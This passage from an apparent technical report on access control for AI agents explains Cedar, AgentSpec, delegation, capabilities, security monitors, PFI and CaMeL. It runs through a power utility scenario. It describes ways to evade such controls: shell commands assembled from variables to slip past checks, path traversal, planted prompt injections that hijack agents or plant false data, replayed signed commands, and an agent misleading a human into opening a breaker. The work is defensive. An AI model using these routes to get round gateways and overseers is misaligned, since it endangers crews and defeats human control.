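| Message the contractor | does not apply | does not apply | does not apply | Deny |
| Close breaker 12, crew register offline | applies | error | does not apply | Allow |

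The first request succeeds because rule 1 permits it and rule 2 concerns only closing. The second fails because rule 2 overrides rule 1, which would otherwise permit it. The third fails by default because no rule permits messages to the contractor.

The fourth answer lets the breaker close even though the register is offline. Without the register, the request has no value for crew_on_line, so rule 2 produces an error. Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, which leaves only rule 1. Default deny doesn't help because rule 1 permits the request. Cedar's designers chose to skip such rules so that one faulty rule, added to a hundred good ones, couldn't make an application refuse every request. That is reasonable for a photo-sharing site, but a utility would much rather have the breaker stay as it is when a rule produces an error.

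The utility can fix this by moving the safety condition into the permit rule:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"maintenance",
  action == Action::"operate_breaker",
  resource == Breaker::"12"
)
when { context.position == "open" || context.crew_on_line == false };
```

If the value is missing when the agent tries to close the breaker, this rule produces the error. Cedar skips the rule, and because no other rule permits the command, the answer is Deny. The gateway can also refuse any request for which Cedar reports an error. A validator catches some of these mistakes in advance by comparing the rules with a schema. According to Cedar's security guidance, the validator detects a rule that reads an optional value without first checking that the value exists. But it will accept rule 2 if the schema wrongly lists the crew's status as always present.

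AWS's hosted service would not solve the utility's problem as it stands. The service turns each tool into a Cedar action and each of the tool's parameters into a typed field, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. A rule can use the time of day as well as the arguments and the caller's identity, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*. But a plain Cedar rule in the service has no field for the state of a crew register. Making the crew's status an argument of the tool would not help, because the model would then supply it.

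Rules can also go wrong when someone edits them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a rule that permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited editions. An editor adds a second condition to the exception, so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new rule permits a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter. Cedar's analysis tool can compare the two versions and report that the new one permits more, but it can't determine which version the business wanted.

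### AgentSpec

Some rules need to do more than permit or refuse a call. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language whose rules have a trigger, a check and an action to enforce. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is outside the user's verified family and, if so, asks the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the model re-examine its plan, although re-examination returns the decision to the model. If no rule applies, the agent proceeds, so a forgotten rule leaves a gap that default deny would close. In tests with a robotic arm, the rules reduced completion of hazardous tasks to zero in all ten categories, while completion of safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Rules for code-writing agents intercepted over 90% of unsafe executions, but the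 researchers had written them from descriptions of the same kinds of risk that they tested, so the result is weaker evidence about risks that nobody has described.

### Arguments that hide their effect

All of these languages rely on the text of an argument to indicate what the command will do. This works for operate_breaker(12, open) but not for a general command such as run_shell(text), because its argument is itself a program, which the command passes to the computer's command interpreter.

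In an example from *CARE* (2026), a system that checks shell commands before they run, an agent stores the deletion command, its options and the path of the system's logs under three short names, then tells the shell to assemble and execute them. A rule that searches for the usual deletion command would miss this, and the logs would be deleted. *CARE* rewrites the command in a plain form before scoring it, so it recognizes and blocks the deletion. However, its parsers disagreed about which words belonged together in some software installation commands wrapped in another shell command. For some commands that receive only a warning, a language model makes the final decision and can approve them, so it can loosen the fixed checks.

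OpenAI takes a more cautious approach in Codex, its coding agent. Suppose a rule allows the command that stages files for a code change, and the agent appends a second command that deletes the whole disk. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex splits a simple chain like this, checks each part and applies the strictest result. *Codex CLI Rules Engine* (2026) reports that Codex treats a script with variables, wildcards, redirection or control flow as a single command and does not try to approve its parts separately.

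Parsing a command cannot reveal effects that depend on something outside its text. A rule might permit the agent to run the script plan.py, but what the script does depends on a file that the agent may have just edited. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, rules on tool calls do not govern the processes those calls start. The slides describe using patterns to block certain command strings as protection against accidents, not against a determined attacker.

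Database queries in SQL have the same problem. If the utility permits only queries that begin with SELECT, the keyword for reading data, a query might still delete records by calling a function stored in the database. A read-only account that cannot call functions with greater rights is safer because the database enforces the limit when the query runs.

Free text to a person is also difficult to control because the software may deliver the right message to the right recipient, and harm can still come from what that person does next. Progent's policy in the to-do example fixes the Slack recipient but leaves the message body unrestricted. At the utility, a rule can stop the agent from opening breaker 12, but the agent may still tell the operator that the crew needs it open at once. If she believes the message, she opens the breaker with her own authority. Restricting the recipient limits who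 can be misled this way, but the text may still be false.

A file path can get around a rule even though it contains no program. Suppose the agent may read any file whose path begins with /orders/. The path /orders/../keys/breaker meets that condition, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so it leads to the breaker's key. A symbolic link, a file that points to another file, can sit inside /orders/ and lead to the same key. The gateway therefore has to resolve a path to the actual file before it checks the rule, and the software must then open that same file, because someone could change the link between the check and the opening. Cedar's guidance recommends normalizing input before evaluation and identifying things by unique, permanent identifiers that are never reused. Otherwise, if a rule names "alice" and she leaves, a new employee with that username inherits her permissions.

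### Narrow commands and what they cost

The usual remedy is to replace a general command with several narrow ones whose arguments have fixed types and few possible values. Instead of run_shell, the utility's agent could have list_drafts() and read_draft(number). A draft number can't contain a second command or a path to another folder. For messages to the contractor, the utility could provide notify_contractor(breaker, notice), where the notice is one of a few fixed texts, so the agent couldn't mislead the contractor with a sentence of its own. The software would look up the breaker's position itself and send the notice that work may begin only if the control system showed the line isolated.

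Declaring an argument as "text" in a schema restricts little, since a shell script is also text. The type has to exclude dangerous values, for example by accepting only a number or an entry from a list. The code that runs the command also has to handle the argument safely. If read_draft inserts its argument into a shell command without checking it, the agent can still use read_draft to run arbitrary shell commands.

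Narrow commands limit the agent to what its developers foresaw. An agent with a shell can combine programs to answer a question nobody anticipated, such as which substations show the same fault after rain. An agent with only narrow commands has to wait until someone writes a suitable tool. AWS similarly argues that using only fixed workflows defeats the purpose of using a language model, although they suit well-understood tasks.

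Inconvenience can also lead people to give up the restrictions. *Stop asking me* (2026), a personal blog post, describes a week spent writing narrow shell patterns for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent kept chaining permitted commands together, and the permission system interrupted it because the system evaluated each chain as a whole. The blogger finally allowed every shell command except a few listed as dangerous. This replaced default deny with a deny list, which an unusual spelling can evade. One person's experience does not show how often people give up restrictions this way.

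One compromise is to allow general commands only where they can do little damage. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes rules that let certain common, harmless commands, such as those that only view proposed code changes, run outside the sandbox without approval. The company can also block specific dangerous commands or require approval for them. The utility could similarly let its agent run any script on a copy of the telemetry, in a sandbox with no passwords and no network connection. The agent could then freely investigate the faults that occur after rain. To operate a breaker or notify the contractor, it would still have to use a narrow command that the gateway can check.

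## On whose authority, and to which recipients

The utility's first Cedar rule permits the maintenance agent to operate breaker 12 but doesn't specify who may request it. If the operator and the contractor can both give the agent tasks, the contractor can use the agent to open a breaker he isn't authorized to open himself. The policy also has to cover the sponsor and the recipient.

### The confused deputy

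Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes how this kind of mistake destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It involved a compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the computer can run:

1. Tymshare wanted the compiler to keep statistics on how people used the programming language. It gave the compiler a licence to write files in the system directory that held the statistics file.
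2. The same directory held the billing file.
3. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file.
4. The operating system saw that the compiler had the licence, so it let the compiler write the debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy argues that no check inside the compiler would have been a good repair. A check for the billing file's name would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and a ban on the whole directory would have blocked users with legitimate access to files there. The compiler's output code had been correct until someone added the licence. After that, the compiler had authority from both the licence and the user who ran it, with no way to specify which to use for each file.

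In two of the joint guidance's scenarios, an agent uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The patching agent deletes firewall logs for someone outside the privileged IT group. In the other scenario, an organization gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses and, through carefully worded requests, gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent issued every command.

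| Case | What the issuer could do | What nobody checked about the sponsor | Which recipients were open to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Write files in the system directory | Whether the user could write the billing file | Every file in the directory |
| Patching agent | Write across the file system | Whether the insider could delete logs | Logs as well as software |
| Procurement agent | Change contracts and approve payments | Whether the party behind the request could do either | Financial systems, email and contracts |

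A shorter list of recipients would have protected the billing file and the firewall logs. It would have helped less with procurement, because an agent that handles contracts and payments needs access to both.

### The effective right

The usual remedy is to make the agent's authority for each command depend on three sets of permissions:

effective right = agent's rights ∩ sponsor's rights ∩ present grant

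The symbol ∩ means what the sets have in common. The agent's rights are everything the utility allows this agent to do, whoever it acts for. The sponsor's rights are what she may do herself, and the present grant is the part of those rights she has delegated to the agent for this task.

Suppose the agent may operate breaker 12 during Tuesday's outage. The operator authorizes it to read telemetry, draft the switching order and open the breaker. The contractor is less careful and authorizes it to do whatever his job requires, which excludes nothing.

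| Command | Agent | Operator | Operator's grant | Agent acting for operator | Contractor | Agent acting for contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry | yes | yes | yes | **yes** | no | no |
| Read drafts | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Write drafts | yes | yes | yes | **yes** | no | no |
| Open breaker 12 | yes | yes | yes | **yes** | no | no |
| Close breaker 12 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
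| Message the operator | yes | no | no | no | yes | **yes** |
| Message the contractor | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

The agent can open breaker 12 on the operator's behalf but can't close it, because her grant doesn't include closing. When it acts for the contractor, it can only message the operator. His grant is broad, but it gives the agent no further rights because he can't delegate rights he doesn't have.

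The formula gives weaker protection against prompt injection. If an attacker plants a sentence that misleads the agent while it works for the operator, the gateway still records her as the sponsor, and the agent can open breaker 12 because her grant covers it. A narrow grant limits which commands the attacker can misuse, but the sponsor check can't detect that the operator never wanted the command.

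One row of the table looks wrong. The agent can't message the operator while it works for her, because she was never given a right to message herself. A strict intersection would also have stopped the compiler from keeping statistics, because its users had no right to write the statistics file. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, therefore gives every agent two separate sets of permissions: its own rights and the delegated rights it exercises for someone else.

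Something then has to determine which set of rights a command uses. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its licence and the user's authority, but Hardy reports that some applications soon needed more than two authorities. With an AI agent, the model shouldn't make this choice, because planted text could lead it to pick the stronger authority. The utility's policy can fix the choice for each command instead. Messages back to the sponsor use the agent's own rights, and breaker operations always use the intersection.

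The formula also assumes a single sponsor. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), from a non-profit body that develops identity standards, describes an agent that serves a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions. Current frameworks cannot express whether such an agent should have the permissions that all twelve share or those that any of them has. In a channel with the operator and the contractor, the shared permissions would leave the utility's agent with no delegated commands, while the combined permissions would let the contractor open the breaker. A better rule treats whoever posted the instruction as the sponsor. Everyone in the channel will still see the agent's answer, so the policy has to check them as recipients.

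### Impersonation

Many organizations avoid these complications by letting the agent log in as the person it works for. The formula then shrinks to

right under impersonation = sponsor's rights

and neither the agent's own limits nor the present grant has any effect. With the operator's password, the utility's agent could close breaker 12 and send the contractor any text it liked.

The OpenID Foundation considers this sharing of credentials the most pressing security threat to agent systems. Its members report that assistants at private equity firms use partners' logins to search documents and email about planned mergers, and that agents at insurance companies decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. In both cases the logs show a person doing the work. These are members' observations, not survey results, but NIST's *Back to the Future* also describes the practice as common. No one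 has to hand over a password, because an agent that runs under an employee's account on her computer already acts as her.

One advantage of impersonation is that an agent logged in as the contractor has no authority beyond his, so he can't use the agent to open the breaker. But an investigator can't tell the agent's actions from the person's, and the utility can't cut off the agent's access without also locking out the operator. For anything beyond simple tool-like operations, the Coalition for Secure AI prefers delegation, in which the request identifies both the agent and the person.

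### Delegation chains

Delegation gets harder when agents instruct one another. Suppose the operator gives agent A a task, A passes part of it to agent B, and B passes part of that to agent C. Authority should only narrow along the way:

C's authority ⊆ B's authority ⊆ A's authority ⊆ operator's authority

On the night of the outage, this could work as follows:

1. The operator lets A read telemetry from the northern district and open breaker 12 at any time before midnight.
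2. A lets B read telemetry from one substation and open breaker 12 before eleven.
3. B lets C open breaker 12 once, between ten and half past ten.
4. If C tries to open breaker 14, or to open breaker 12 at a quarter to eleven, the gateway refuses.
5. If the operator withdraws her grant at a quarter past ten, B and C lose their authority along with A.

The Coalition for Secure AI asks for this kind of cascading withdrawal and advises organizations to set a maximum length for the chains they control. The joint guidance recommends prohibiting agents from starting unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. The OpenID Foundation points out that without such a record, the request that reaches the service at the end of a chain may identify only "Agent D" as the requester. The service then can't compute the effective right, because the request doesn't identify the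 sponsor.

Strict narrowing can conflict with least privilege. Suppose A only coordinates the work and has no reason to operate breakers. If A can pass on only what it may do itself, the utility must give A the right to open breaker 12 just so that C can receive it. Instead, the operator's grant could name C as the only agent that may use the right. A could then carry the grant to C but couldn't use it to open the breaker. C's rights still can't exceed the operator's, and A has less power to misuse if it is misled.

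Narrowing permissions along each chain also doesn't prevent agents from combining them. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that two agents can pass data or relay calls to do together what neither could do alone. One agent at the utility might be allowed to read crew locations and another to email outside firms. Together they could send the locations outside the utility even if each call stayed within its own limits. Only a rule that follows data from one call to the next would catch this.

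### Standards for carrying authority

Several standards could carry this information with a request, and most build on OAuth, a framework that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. An authorization server issues the program a token, which the program presents to a service to gain access.

OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) lets an agent trade the token it received for a new one intended for the next service. The new token can identify both the agent and the person it acts for, and it can carry fewer rights. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) describe those rights more precisely. Ordinary tokens use short labels such as "breakers", which would cover every breaker the utility owns, while a rich request can specify the opening of breaker 12. Both are finished standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's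 technical standards.

According to the IETF (2026), Transaction Tokens preserve the identities of the user and the software, along with the authorization context, through a whole series of calls within one trusted domain, such as a single company's systems. They are not yet a standard. The working group's last call for comments ended on April 10, 2026, and the July version, *Txn-Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, 2026), is still an Internet-Draft, which its editors can change or replace. The open issues Dmitry (2026) listed during the last call included how to narrow a token to particular target programs and how to use one across domains. The OpenID Foundation wrote in March that few systems had implemented the specification.

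In *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, Raut (2026) proposes two additional fields, "actor" for the agent that performs the action and "principal" for whoever set it to work. These correspond closely to issuer and sponsor. In May, the proposal was an individual draft that no working group had adopted. In June, a separate specification for carrying identity and authorization from one domain to another had final approval and was awaiting publication, according to the IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026).

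AuthZEN's Authorization API instead standardizes the messages between an enforcement point and a decision point, so that neither depends on how the other works (OpenID Foundation, *AuthZEN Working Group*). The utility could then replace its policy engine without rebuilding its gateway. The OpenID Foundation approved version 1.0 as final in January (*Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 2026). In June the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced two more working group drafts. One covers calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. The other covers actions that a policy can authorize only after something else has happened, such as an approval, and might give "ask" a standard form.

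None of this guarantees that authority narrows. Gazitt (2026), in *AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance*, observes that many OAuth specifications leave token issuance decisions to local policy. An authorization server could therefore follow the token exchange standard and still give B a broader token than A had. The utility has to write the narrowing rule itself. Gazitt's draft would let the server have an AuthZEN decision point apply it.

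### Capabilities

The lost billing records led Hardy to the more radical conclusion that systems should use capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder described. An identity-based check identifies who is asking and consults a list of what that principal may do. A capability carries the permission itself, so presenting it both identifies the object and authorizes the action.

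In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the output file. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't supply one, and typing the file's name has no effect. Unix systems already handle open files similarly. In UT Austin's lecture slides, *The Confused Deputy*, a launcher program opens the debugging file and gives the compiler the open file instead of its name.

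At the utility, the operator's software could issue a ticket to open breaker 12 once before midnight. The contractor would have no such ticket to give the agent, so he couldn't get it to open the breaker for him. Hardy also says that capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, though he worked for Key Logic, which built a capability-based system. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two approaches are fundamentally different, so the choice affects more than how a system stores the access matrix.

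Capabilities also have weaknesses. Anyone who steals a simple ticket can use it, a danger NIST also sees in long-lived access tokens. One remedy is to require the presenter to prove that it holds a particular cryptographic key, but this makes the check depend on identity again. An AI agent can also use the wrong ticket. If it holds one from the operator and another from the contractor, planted text may lead the model to use the operator's ticket for the contractor's request. The gateway should therefore keep the tickets outside the model's context and attach only those from the current sponsor.

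### Rules on recipients

A command with the right sponsor can still go to the wrong place. The joint guidance mentions an email assistant that can write to any inbox, and attackers who publish malicious agents under names that resemble legitimate ones. The policy therefore needs a list of recipients for each command, with default deny for everyone else. The utility's list for its maintenance agent might look like this:

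| Recipient | What the agent may send | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Short messages | She can open and close breakers |
| Contractor | Fixed notices about a line | His crew relies on them for its safety |
| Second agent | Requests with fixed fields, along with the sponsor's grant | It may have permissions that the first agent lacks |
| Equipment maker's agent | Fault codes, but no crew or customer data | The utility doesn't control what it does next |
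| Breaker 12 | "Open", during the outage | The effect is physical and immediate |

Outside agents are the hardest to list, because the utility may not know in advance which ones it will meet. The Coalition for Secure AI says an organization can either register outside agents beforehand, which gives strong guarantees but takes effort, or check signed, short-lived credentials with each request. The coalition suggests giving unknown agents conservative permissions, such as read-only access.

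Recipients also need to check who is contacting them. If the second agent acts on any message that appears to come from the maintenance agent, an attacker only has to forge one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents authenticate each other and that organizations require digital signatures on commands. They also recommend checking that each message is intact and fresh. Without a freshness check, an attacker could record Tuesday's genuine order to open breaker 12 and send it again on Wednesday, and the signature would still be valid. Some equipment can't verify signatures, so the gateway or control system in front of it has to do so.

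A valid signature shows which agent sent a command and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the agent had the authority to send it or that planted text hadn't misled the agent. An early draft under discussion at the IETF would let the receiving service also require a token for the specific operation. The service sends back a challenge that describes the operation, an authorization server obtains any approval needed, and the agent returns with the token. The breaker control system could then require proof that someone had approved this particular opening of breaker 12, whatever other tokens the agent held.

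### When a message acts as a command

A policy can forbid a command and still permit a message that brings it about. This happens when four conditions hold:

- The policy lets the agent send the message to the recipient.
- The policy doesn't let the agent issue the command.
- The recipient has the authority to issue the command.
- The recipient issues it because of the message.

The utility can check the first three conditions in advance by looking for permitted recipients with rights the agent lacks. The operator is one such recipient, since she can close breaker 12 on a night when she has authorized the agent only to open it. The fourth condition depends on how the recipient responds, which an access matrix does not record.

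If the maintenance agent sends a command to another agent, the utility can require the message to include the original sponsor and grant. The gateway then checks permissions across the whole chain. It refuses a command to close the breaker, even if the second agent has permission to close it, because the operator never gave the maintenance agent that permission.

This works only if the second agent treats the message as a request. Suppose its job is to open any breaker that overheats, and the maintenance agent sends it a false temperature. The second agent then opens the breaker as part of its own job, and the record names nobody else as the sponsor. The joint guidance describes a similar failure, in which agents accept other agents' invented output as true and pass the errors on. To prevent this, the second agent's rules would have to depend on where the temperature reading came from.

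If the recipient is a person, no token can limit what she does next. The utility can at least show the line's actual state beside the agent's message, so she doesn't have to rely on the message alone.

Computer scientists recognized indirect access of this kind long before AI agents. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, model a process that can't read a file but has an "indirect" right to another process that can. They represent this as a read right that the first process holds only for a moment, and they still count it as a possible leak.

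### Whether a right can ever leak

Before the operator gives A the right to open breaker 12, she might want to know who could eventually get it. Harrison and colleagues call this the safety question. Their model has an access matrix and a fixed set of commands that can change it. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys principals and objects. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not contain it before.

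They proved that no general procedure can answer this question for every such system. The proof uses the Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. It was already known that no procedure can determine, for every Turing machine, whether the machine will ever reach its final state. The researchers showed that an access matrix can imitate any of these machines:

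1. Each cell of the tape becomes a principal that owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the principal has over itself. The machine's current state becomes another right, held by the principal whose cell the machine is reading.
3. Each move of the machine becomes a command that tests for these rights and replaces them. If the machine needs more tape, the command creates a new principal.
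4. The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state.

A procedure that could predict every leak could therefore also predict whether any Turing machine would reach its final state, which is impossible. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper and a small gap in this proof, but the result stands. Whether a right can leak is undecidable even in systems that never remove rights, according to Purdue University's lecture *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

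Some systems can still be proved safe despite the theorem. Tripunitara and Li give an example with a user named Alice, who owns a file but has no right to read it. A file's owner can give someone the right to read it only if the owner already has that right. Creating a file gives ownership of it but not the right to read it. Since nobody has a read right at the start, nobody can ever obtain one, however many users and files the system creates.

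Safety is also decidable for whole classes of systems, including those without commands that create principals or objects. However, Harrison and colleagues show that the general problem for these systems is so hard that large cases are probably impractical to solve. Limiting the number of agents therefore makes the question answerable in principle, but not necessarily easy. Better-designed rules can help more. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 in which the time needed to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size.

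### Agents that create sub-agents

Some agents can create sub-agents for parts of a task, and the joint guidance warns that operators may not always see this happen. If agents can create others and pass on rights under arbitrary rules, the theorem covers the utility's system, and no checker can give the right answer for every set of rules the utility might write.

The utility can avoid the problem by choosing simple rules, such as requiring that a new agent's rights be a subset of its creator's and that agents pass on only rights they already have. Under these two rules, no agent in the group can ever obtain a right over breaker 12 that none of them had at the start, no matter how many sub-agents they create. If one of them did have the right, the utility can trace which agents might receive it by following the permitted delegations.

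This analysis has to leave out the operator. She can grant the right to anyone at any time, so if she were included, the answer would always be that the right can leak. Harrison and colleagues recommend removing principals whom the owner trusts not to pass the right on. The utility can reasonably remove the operator but should keep its agents in the analysis, because planted text can mislead them into passing on any right the rules allow.

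These conclusions hold only if sub-agents can't get rights by another route, such as a copy of their creator's key. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents and keys and denying access to any that aren't listed. A sub-agent at the utility would then start with no permissions, and the gateway would refuse its commands until the utility's software had registered it under its own key with a recorded grant and an expiry time.

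## Rules that depend on earlier actions and the origin of data

Two commands can be harmless on their own but harmful together. Rules that check one call at a time, as Progent's do, can't prevent this. Suppose the utility gives its maintenance agent two more permissions. To plan repairs, the agent may read a security assessment that lists the substations with broken locks or outdated controllers. At the operator's request, it may also send the contractor short messages to answer questions about routine work.

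On Monday the contractor asks which substations are due for tree trimming. The agent reads the maintenance calendar and replies "4, 7 and 19". On Tuesday someone who has broken into the contractor's mailbox asks which substations have broken locks. The agent reads the assessment and gives the same reply.

Both replies are the same command with the same arguments, issuer, sponsor and recipient. A rule based only on the call must treat both replies the same way, so it either blocks Monday's useful reply or allows Tuesday's leak. Forbidding the agent to read the assessment would stop the leak, but then the agent couldn't plan the repairs. The policy has to depend on what the agent did before it sent the message, or on where the numbers came from.

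### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies of this kind a monitor can enforce. His monitor watches a program step by step and stops it just before a step would break the policy. It knows the run up to that point, but not what comes later or what the program would have done in other circumstances. It can only enforce a policy that meets three conditions:

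- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such policies safety properties. Informally, a safety property has the form "this never happens".

Schneider describes these policies with security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and a list of the steps that may follow in each state. His first example forbids a program to send anything after it has read a file. The utility could use a similar automaton with two states:

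- In the state "unread", where every run starts, the agent may take any step. If it reads the assessment, the automaton moves to "read". After any other step it stays in "unread".
- In the state "read", the agent may take any step except sending a message to the contractor. The automaton stays in "read" until the run ends.

Here is the automaton on a run of five steps:

| Step | Proposed command | State before | Answer | State after |
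|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_calendar() | unread | permit | unread |
| 2 | send_message(contractor, "4, 7 and 19") | unread | permit | unread |
| 3 | read_assessment() | unread | permit | read |
| 4 | send_message(operator, "Repairs planned") | read | permit | read |
| 5 | send_message(contractor, "4, 7 and 19") | read | deny | read |

Steps 2 and 5 are identical calls, but the automaton allows step 2 and rejects step 5. Schneider's monitor would then end the run. The utility's gateway could return an error instead, and according to Schneider, giving monitors that option doesn't change which policies they can enforce.

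The three conditions exclude some policies that the utility might want. For example, such a monitor can't guarantee that the agent eventually answers every question from the contractor. However long he has waited, the agent might still answer at the next step, so the monitor can never declare a violation. With a ten-minute deadline, the monitor could detect a violation but not prevent it, because it can stop the agent but can't stop time from passing. A monitor that can act on its own can enforce more policies. The gateway could, for instance, send the contractor a standard reply after nine minutes.

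Policies about information flow fail the condition on single runs. Whether Tuesday's message leaks anything depends on what the agent would have written if the assessment had listed other substations. If it would still have sent "4, 7 and 19", the message reveals nothing about the locks, but a monitor that sees only one run can't be used to check this. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy that implies the intended one. The utility's automaton does the same by blocking every message to the contractor after step 3, including the answer about tree trimming.

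The automaton also depends on a complete list of the ways to send a message. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways, some of them well hidden. Relaying the numbers through the second agent could be one of them.

### Labels that follow the data

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what it has passed through. The automaton remembers one fact about the whole run, whereas provenance attaches the history to each value. A system usually needs two labels for this. One marks a value as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When a program computes a result from several inputs, the labels combine:

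untrusted(result) = untrusted(input 1) or untrusted(input 2) or …

readers(result) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2) ∩ …

For example, the contractor's work report is untrusted, and both the contractor and the operator may read it. The assessment is trusted, but only the operator may read it. If the agent drafts a switching order from both, the draft is untrusted and only the operator may read it. The agent therefore can't send the draft to the contractor, who isn't on its list of readers, or operate a breaker whose number it took from the draft, because the draft is untrusted.

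The trust label matters even when the data look ordinary. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of how to trace what agents do, concludes that unsafe behaviour can arise from influence as well as from content. The number 12 is not suspicious in itself, so whether the agent should act on it depends on whether it came from the operator or from a line planted in the report.

In ordinary software, the code shows which inputs go into each result, but any part of a language model's context may affect its output. A cautious system therefore gives each output the combined labels of everything in the context, which soon makes every output untrusted. Prompt Flow Integrity and CaMeL avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the commands.

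### Prompt Flow Integrity

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, split an agent in two. The trusted agent reads the user's request and holds the full permissions. The untrusted agent reads outside material and, by default, can't call any tools. Suppose the operator asks for a switching order that uses the inspection date in the contractor's report:

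1. The trusted agent calls the tool that fetches the report. Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) stores the text in a table and shows the trusted agent only a placeholder, #DATA0.
2. The trusted agent asks the untrusted agent for the date in #DATA0 and specifies the format of the answer.
3. The untrusted agent reads the report and returns a date, which PFI stores as #DATA1.
4. The trusted agent writes the draft with #DATA1 in it, and PFI inserts the actual date when the command runs. Because the untrusted agent couldn't have written the draft itself, PFI first shows the operator the date and its source and asks for approval.

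A planted instruction in the report can therefore mislead only the untrusted agent. PFI also alerts the user if untrusted data would appear in the final answer. The trusted agent sometimes has to read the text itself, for instance when the operator tells it to follow the steps in a manual. PFI allows this only if the trusted agent requests it and the user approves.

Kim and colleagues tested PFI with four models on modified versions of two benchmarks. They added attacks to AgentDojo that plant false information instead of instructions, and replaced some tasks that relied on ratings with tasks that relied on user reviews, which are easier to fake. The other benchmark, AgentBench OS, consists of tasks with shell commands, in which the attacker could write to a shared folder.

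| | AgentDojo, plain agent | AgentDojo, PFI | AgentBench OS, plain agent | AgentBench OS, PFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with no successful attack, four models | 27.84% | 55.67% | 2.63% | 67.79% |
| Tasks with a successful attack, GPT-4o | 81.44% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Average time per task | 5.45 s | 8.91 s | 3.15 s | 9.91 s |
| Average tokens per task | 5,731 | 10,923 | 3,308 | 11,709 |

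Kim and colleagues report attack success rates of zero partly because they counted an attack as failed whenever PFI alerted the user, on the grounds that the user might refuse. A user who approved everything would have let some of the attacks through. On AgentDojo, PFI raised 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for a system that asked about every tool call. Kim and colleagues also report no false alarms, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reach a privileged command, even if the data are harmless.

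PFI also made some tasks fail. For each model, the researchers examined 108 tasks that the plain agent completed and PFI did not, and traced just over half of the failures to misused placeholders. They expect better prompts or further training to help, which seems plausible because the models had never learned to work with placeholders.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, has a model write the whole plan before the system reads any untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how the parts work together:

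- A privileged model sees the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
- A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted data.
- An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and records the sources and permitted readers of every value.
- Before each tool call, a policy function examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

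If the operator asks for the inspection date in the contractor's report, the plan might be:

```
report = read_report("contractor")
date = extract("inspection date", report)
send_message("operator", date)
```

A planted instruction can't add a fourth line to this program, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the report. But the report can still make the quarantined model return a false date, and if a plan took the recipient's address from the report, the attacker could choose the recipient. CaMeL therefore needs the labels as well as the plan, so that a policy can block any message whose recipient came from the report or whose text the recipient has no right to read.

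*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo while task performance stayed comparable. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a harder test, in which attackers planted data. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's two models but no data tracking, and 23.1% with tracking and explicit policies. Only a strict version that also tracked implicit flows reduced the rate to zero.

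An implicit flow occurs when data affect which steps a program takes. For example, if a plan sends the contractor a fixed notice only when the assessment lists his substation, he can infer from the notice that his substation is listed, even though the notice contains no text from the assessment. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to define in real settings than in a benchmark.

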